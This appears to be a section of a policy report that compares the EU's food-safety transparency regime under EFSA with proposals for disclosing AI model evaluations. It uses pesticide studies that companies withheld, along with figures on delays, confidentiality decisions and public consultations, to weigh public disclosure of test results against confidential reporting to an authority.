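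But readers can detect selective reporting without seeing the questions. They need to know that the developer ran the test, which version of the model it used, whether the safeguards were on, how many questions it asked, how it scored the answers and what the result was. In the virology test of o3, the important detail was whether each question had one correct answer or several, and knowing that does not help anyone grow a virus. The developer could publish these details and give the questions and the model's answers to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest.

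This is a good answer for most tests, but a score can itself be sensitive. Criminals can use a very high score on a hacking test to identify a model worth stealing. Once the model is released, they can test it themselves and learn little more from the score, so it makes sense to publish results at release and not before.

Readers who cannot see the questions cannot judge whether they were hard enough or whether the answer key was right, so they have to trust whoever has seen them. And if developers could decide for themselves what was too dangerous to publish, some would use that as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results. An AI version of the food rules would therefore need to add the risk of misuse as a ground for secrecy, and to have an authority rule on each request, as EFSA does for commercial secrets.

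### Telling the authority instead of the public

If an authority has to see the sensitive material anyway, developers could report only to it and not to the public. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, discusses an older idea like this, "qualified transparency", inspired by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's work, including a 2010 article. Trusted expert bodies would have full access to a company's systems and test them in the public interest, but would have to keep what they learned confidential. These bodies would need expertise, impartiality and the power to enforce the rules. Söderlund argues that the AI Act gives them these in principle, but expects trouble in practice, because the authorities have a great deal to oversee and many AI systems are hard to understand even with full access.

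An authority can see things that no developer would publish. The Commission's draft rules provide for access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and to the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission could also make the developer switch off any logging that would let the developer watch the tests. EU trade secrets law does not prevent this access, because it permits disclosure to authorities where other laws require it in the public interest. Confidentiality might also make the written reports better, because a developer that expects competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers to read them has a reason to write less.

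The summary of training content is the only information that Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to make public. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, examine how trade secrets should limit that summary. Under their proposal, a company that claims secrecy would have to justify the claim, and the authority would decide and record its reasons so that others could review them. Everything else would stay public rather than go only to the authority.

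Margoni and King draw on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not defeat a request for information just by invoking trade secrecy. They also criticise the Commission's training summary template because it leaves too many decisions to the developers. They do not discuss evaluations, but their argument would support disclosing evaluations through a procedure much like EFSA's, in which publication is the rule and the applicant has to argue for each exception.

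The main problem with reporting only to an authority is that nobody outside can check what it does with the reports. According to Uuk, the Commission's draft rules did not provide for publishing the outcomes of its evaluations or reporting on the status of its proceedings. The draft's requirements for outside experts were also weaker than EFSA's. EFSA's experts declare their interests over the previous five years, and EFSA publishes the declarations. Under the draft, only certain ties to the industry over the previous 12 months counted, and experts did not have to submit a declaration.

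The Hugging Face incident shows how this looks from outside. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. LawAI says OpenAI also disclosed it to the AI Office. These accounts could both be true if the blog post came first, but it should be easier to find out when a regulator learned of a serious incident.

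Secrecy also makes abuse harder to rule out. The Center for American Progress points out that, under the unpublished US framework, the administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model and let a competitor's through. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders couldn't tell if they happened.

Before 2021 the EU did something close to this in food safety, which contributed to the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. EFSA may well have been right, but people who could not read the company studies had no good way to tell.

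Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a compromise in which each developer would hire a qualified outsider to assess its tests and risk reports and publish the assessment. The public would then read the verdict of someone outside the company who had read the full material. But if the developer chooses and pays the reviewer, it has the same kind of influence that a food company has over its laboratory. The reviews would be more credible if developers paid into a common fund and the authority assigned the reviewers.

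## What the rules have done in food safety

EFSA has applied the rules since March 2021, so some of the arguments on both sides can be tested against its record. Good figures exist on how many studies companies register and how many people comment on them, but much less is known about whether registration has exposed any hidden studies.

### Withheld studies

A 2001 study found that one form of glyphosate affected movement in the offspring of exposed rats. Mie and Rudén (2022) reported in *What you don’t know can still hurt you* that one of the companies that later applied to renew glyphosate's EU approval had paid for the study, but the application did not include it. The companies were not seeking approval for that form.

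Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, then looked for similar cases. They took 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain, all of which companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and checked whether each was in the latest EU application for the same substance. Nine (26%) were missing. EU law already required companies to include every study they had done or justify leaving it out, and the researchers found no justification for any of the nine.

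| Pesticide | How EU authorities learned of the study | Effect on regulation by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Austria requested it while assessing a renewal | Lower exposure limits, which restrict some uses |
| Buprofezin | The researchers told EFSA in 2022 | Unknown |
| Ethoprophos | EFSA noticed in 2017 that it was missing | Contributed to the loss of approval |
| Fenamidone | The researchers told EFSA in 2022 | Possible, but the pesticide had already lost its approval |
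| Fenamiphos | The researchers commented in a 2018 consultation | None |
| Fluazinam | EFSA or a national authority found it by 2021 | Possible |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | The researchers told EFSA in 2022 | Possible |
| Pymetrozine | Germany learned of it around 2017 | Contributed to a classification as a suspected reproductive hazard |
| Pyridaben | The researchers told EFSA in 2022 | Possible |

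Three of the missing studies affected regulation once authorities read them, and four more might. The 26% figure covers only one type of study, which the EU does not routinely require, so it is not an estimate for pesticide studies in general. The method also could not find studies that companies had withheld from both the EU and the United States.

The nine cases also do not prove intent. EU authorities had evaluated the ethoprophos study in 2005, and it was missing only from the 2016 renewal application, which a different company submitted. The company that had paid for the abamectin research was also not among those applying for renewal. Mie and Rudén could not tell in such cases whether the first company had failed to share the study or the renewal applicant had failed to submit it.

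All nine studies date from 2001 to 2007, before companies had to notify EFSA of their studies. Mie and Rudén think that notification effectively prevents the same thing from happening to studies begun since March 2021, provided that EFSA enforces it strictly. This may be too optimistic. Article 32b covers studies that a company carries out to support an EU application, but a company may test a pesticide because American regulators ask it to, as the EPA did with the fenamidone study. The company could then argue that it had no duty to notify EFSA. If it later added the study to an EU application, it would risk a six-month wait, so it would have a reason to leave the study out.

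The second notification, from the laboratory, would probably not have helped either. The laboratory is known for eight of the nine studies, of which three were done in Kansas and five in England. American laboratories have no automatic duty to notify EFSA. England was in the EU at the time, but its laboratories have had no such duty since Brexit.

A better check would use lists that companies do not control, such as the EPA's records. Mie and Rudén suggest comparing companies' applications with laboratories' lists of ongoing and finished studies, which inspectors already look at when they enforce Good Laboratory Practice, the quality standard for industry safety studies. EFSA's audits are more limited because they test the quality of studies that companies submitted and cannot reveal one that a company left out. EFSA (2026) reports that in 2025 it picked 18 studies for audit under the standard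 and requested three more audits. Of the 17 audits that finished by the end of the year, one could not confirm that the study met the standard.

Companies have used the register, which received 26,473 studies between March 2021 and November 2024, according to EFSA's slides, or about 600 a month. Roughly two-thirds were about pesticides. The total does not show how often EFSA caught a missing study by comparing the register with an application. Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because companies might have stopped hiding studies or might be leaving them out of both the register and their applications.

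The register will also take a long time to cover most of the evidence. Of the 318 pesticide substances that Mie and Rudén counted as approved, only four had received their first approval in the previous five years, and companies that renew an older approval generally reuse their old studies. An AI register would have a smaller backlog because developers replace their models often.

The earlier duty to submit every study was weakly enforced. Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which a pesticide company had been prosecuted in the EU for withholding one. By comparison, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to withholding safety data on a diabetes drug from American regulators and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million. The six-month wait is at least an automatic penalty, though it applies only to newer studies.

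### Delay and cost

By November 2024, companies had submitted 791 applications for products other than pesticides, and 602 of these had passed the validity check. The other 189 were not all rejections, because they include applications that EFSA was still checking. For pesticides, 182 of 286 applications had passed.

The system started slowly. EFSA's yearly figures show that 77 non-pesticide applications arrived in 2021 and only 12 passed the check that year. In 2022, 227 arrived and 135 passed, and in each of the next two years about 240 arrived and 230 passed. This pattern fits the idea that companies and EFSA needed time to learn the new procedures. But the figures do not separate problems with notification from other gaps in an application, and some 2021 applications would have been waiting for their first check at the end of the year anyway.

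Companies needed a lot of help. In the same period, EFSA answered or received 6,362 questions about application procedures, about 30% of them on pesticides. It received only 184 requests for the formal advice that the regulation introduced. Requests rose from 42 in 2023 to 63 in the first 11 months of 2024, after EFSA began offering more support to small companies and makers of novel foods.

Many people complain that EFSA's assessments are slow, but notification does not seem to be the main cause. In 2025, EFSA met its deadlines for 92% of non-pesticide applications and 69% of pesticide applications. It attributes the slow pace to poor applications, which make it stop the clock and ask for more information, and to a shortage of pesticide assessors at EFSA and in the member states. It wants to cut the time its scientific work takes by 20% between 2023 and the end of 2027. The minutes of its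 board's June meeting (EFSA, 2026) describe plans for better advice to applicants, stricter management of poor applications and fewer repeated clock stops.

However, these figures would miss most of the harm that notification could do. The six-month wait for an unregistered study comes before EFSA's deadline starts running, so EFSA could meet every deadline while some companies were delayed by half a year. The disputes over starting dates, and the complaint to the Ombudsman about late notifications for novel foods, show that some companies have had trouble with the rule, but not how many or how badly they were affected.

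Industry also objects to how EFSA spends its money. EU Specialty Food Ingredients, a trade association, wants the agency to put risk assessment and communication ahead of administrative work, according to Food Ingredients First's *EC evaluates European Food Safety Authority to boost specialty food ingredient sector*. The complaint is partly fair, since every notification and redacted page takes staff time. But EFSA's spending on assessing products that need approval has also grown under the new rules, from €22 million in 2023 to €27.6 million in 2025.

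### Confidentiality requests

The record of EFSA suggests that an authority can make hundreds of decisions a year on company secrets. EFSA made 518 confidentiality decisions in 2025, roughly as many as in 2024. It says the process has stabilised since 2023, when it began to reorganise the work and bring in more people.

The number of decisions also exceeds the number of applications, which was about 300 of all kinds in the first 11 months of 2024. One likely reason is that companies keep adding documents during an assessment, and each new batch may contain something they want to keep secret. An authority that copied this procedure would have to plan for more than one dispute per application.

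The total number of decisions doesn't measure how much information EFSA kept secret, because it would be the same whether EFSA refused most of what companies ask for or granted nearly all of it.

### Who uses the published studies

Few people comment on the studies that EFSA publishes. EFSA's slides compare three kinds of public consultation between March 2021 and November 2024:

| What the public could comment on | Consultations | Comments |
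|---|---|---|
| Official assessment reports on pesticides | 131 | 1,079 |
| Applications that had passed the validity check | 559 | 48 |
| Studies that companies planned for a renewal | 133 | 8 |

EFSA consults the public on applications to ask whether anyone knows of other relevant studies. These 559 consultations drew one comment for every 12 held. Consultations on plans for new studies drew one for every 17, so the public has contributed almost nothing to study design.

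Interest in the assessment reports was also very uneven. The report on glyphosate drew 465 comments and the one on metam, which farmers use to disinfect soil, drew 292. If the total includes these two, the other 129 reports averaged between two and three comments each. People evidently comment when a product is already controversial. They may also find it easier to respond to an authority's report, which evaluates the evidence, than to a company's files.

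The number of comments is a poor measure of how many people read the files. A university researcher or a competitor can download a study and learn from it without ever writing to EFSA. A single comment can also be valuable. The authorities learned of the missing fenamiphos study from a comment that Mie and Rudén submitted in 2018, although the study turned out to make no difference.

Their later work is the best evidence that publication helps outsiders find omissions. They compared American records with EU application summaries on EFSA's website, and in 2022 told EFSA about four missing studies. Most of those summaries dated from before March 2021, so little of this was due to the Transparency Regulation. Such checks should be easier now that EFSA also publishes the studies themselves.

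Outsiders also have reason to want the full data. In six of the nine cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the test laboratory's conclusions with those of a government agency. In four of the six, the agency set the highest dose that did no harm to the offspring lower than the laboratory had. In a fifth, the dose was the same, but the agency identified a more serious effect. Readers who saw only the laboratory's summary would usually have formed a more favourable impression than the agencies did.

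### Public trust

In 2025, 79% of EU citizens agreed that there were regulations to make sure their food was safe, six percentage points more than in 2022, according to EFSA's *More and more Europeans know how EU food safety works*. Pesticides were still the most common concern, at 39%, slightly less than in 2022, according to the version on AlphaGalileo, a science news service.

These results measure awareness and worry, not trust. People can know the rules exist and still believe companies get around them. A fall in concern about pesticides might mean people trust the authorities more, or that they have started worrying about something else. Concern about microplastics rose by four points over the same period.

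Even a clear rise in trust would not show that the regulation caused it. Both surveys took place after the rules began to apply, so neither shows what people thought before. Most citizens have probably never heard of the register. They are more likely to have seen one of EFSA's publicity campaigns, which reached millions of people, or news about a particular food scare. There is also no similar group of Europeans still living under the old rules to compare them with.

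In a smaller survey of more than 1,100 people who deal with EFSA, 70% were satisfied with its risk assessments in 2025, up from 65% the year before, and 76% were satisfied with its impartiality. Satisfaction with the assessments was 88% among EFSA's partners, such as scientific experts and national authorities, but only 52% among stakeholders such as consumer groups, environmental organisations and academics. These stakeholders were among the most likely to demand access to the glyphosate studies, and almost half of them are still not satisfied after four years of publication. The figures do not show whether transparency explains these levels of satisfaction. Respondents overall were least satisfied with EFSA's speed and its engagement with outsiders.

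The European Public Health Association is more positive. In its submission to the Commission, it says that EFSA has become more transparent and independent and that this has reinforced public trust, though that is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

### The evaluation and the proposed changes

The Commission was due to finish evaluating EFSA's performance by 28 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches evaluation of EFSA’s mandate*. The evaluation covers 2017 to 2024, which includes almost four years under the new rules. A public consultation in early 2025 drew 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities (Food Safety News' *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey*, 2025).

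The European Commission does not appear to have published the evaluation. Its contractors finished a supporting study in December 2025, but a Commission staff paper still listed that study as "forthcoming" in late May 2026, two months after the deadline. The evaluation was not on the agenda of EFSA's public board meetings in March and June.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would extend EFSA's advice to study design and reform its scientific panels so that they work faster. The Commission argues that biotechnology companies need quicker assessments, but some of the changes would also apply to other products. Commission staff add that approval procedures directly affect the time and cost of bringing a biotechnology product to market (European Commission, May 2026).

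Advice on study design could prevent some bad studies, which a register of titles and dates cannot do. It would also have EFSA's staff help plan evidence that its panels later judge. At EFSA's March board meeting, members thought early advice could help improve applications and reduce delays, but they wanted clear safeguards (EFSA, 2026).

The Commission proposed the Biotech Act without a formal impact assessment because it considered the matter too urgent. It published an analysis five months later. The bill was still a proposal when that analysis reached the Council in June 2026.

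A second proposal, the food and feed safety omnibus, could weaken the transparency rules more, although that is not its stated purpose. The French member of parliament Benoît Biteau noted in a letter reproduced in EFSA's *Omnibus X* (2026) that one of its main aims is to give pesticides authorisations of unlimited duration. The consumer group foodwatch (2026) complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had not justified its choice of laws to amend. For example, the package covers feed additives but not food additives. The group wanted each law reviewed separately.

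A pesticide whose approval never expired would not need renewing, so consultations on studies planned for renewals would become rarer. Those consultations drew only eight comments in almost four years, but the busiest consultation of all, on the glyphosate assessment report, was also part of a renewal. Renewals give authorities and outside researchers a reason to re-examine old evidence. Austria asked for the abamectin studies during a renewal, more than a decade after the first of them.
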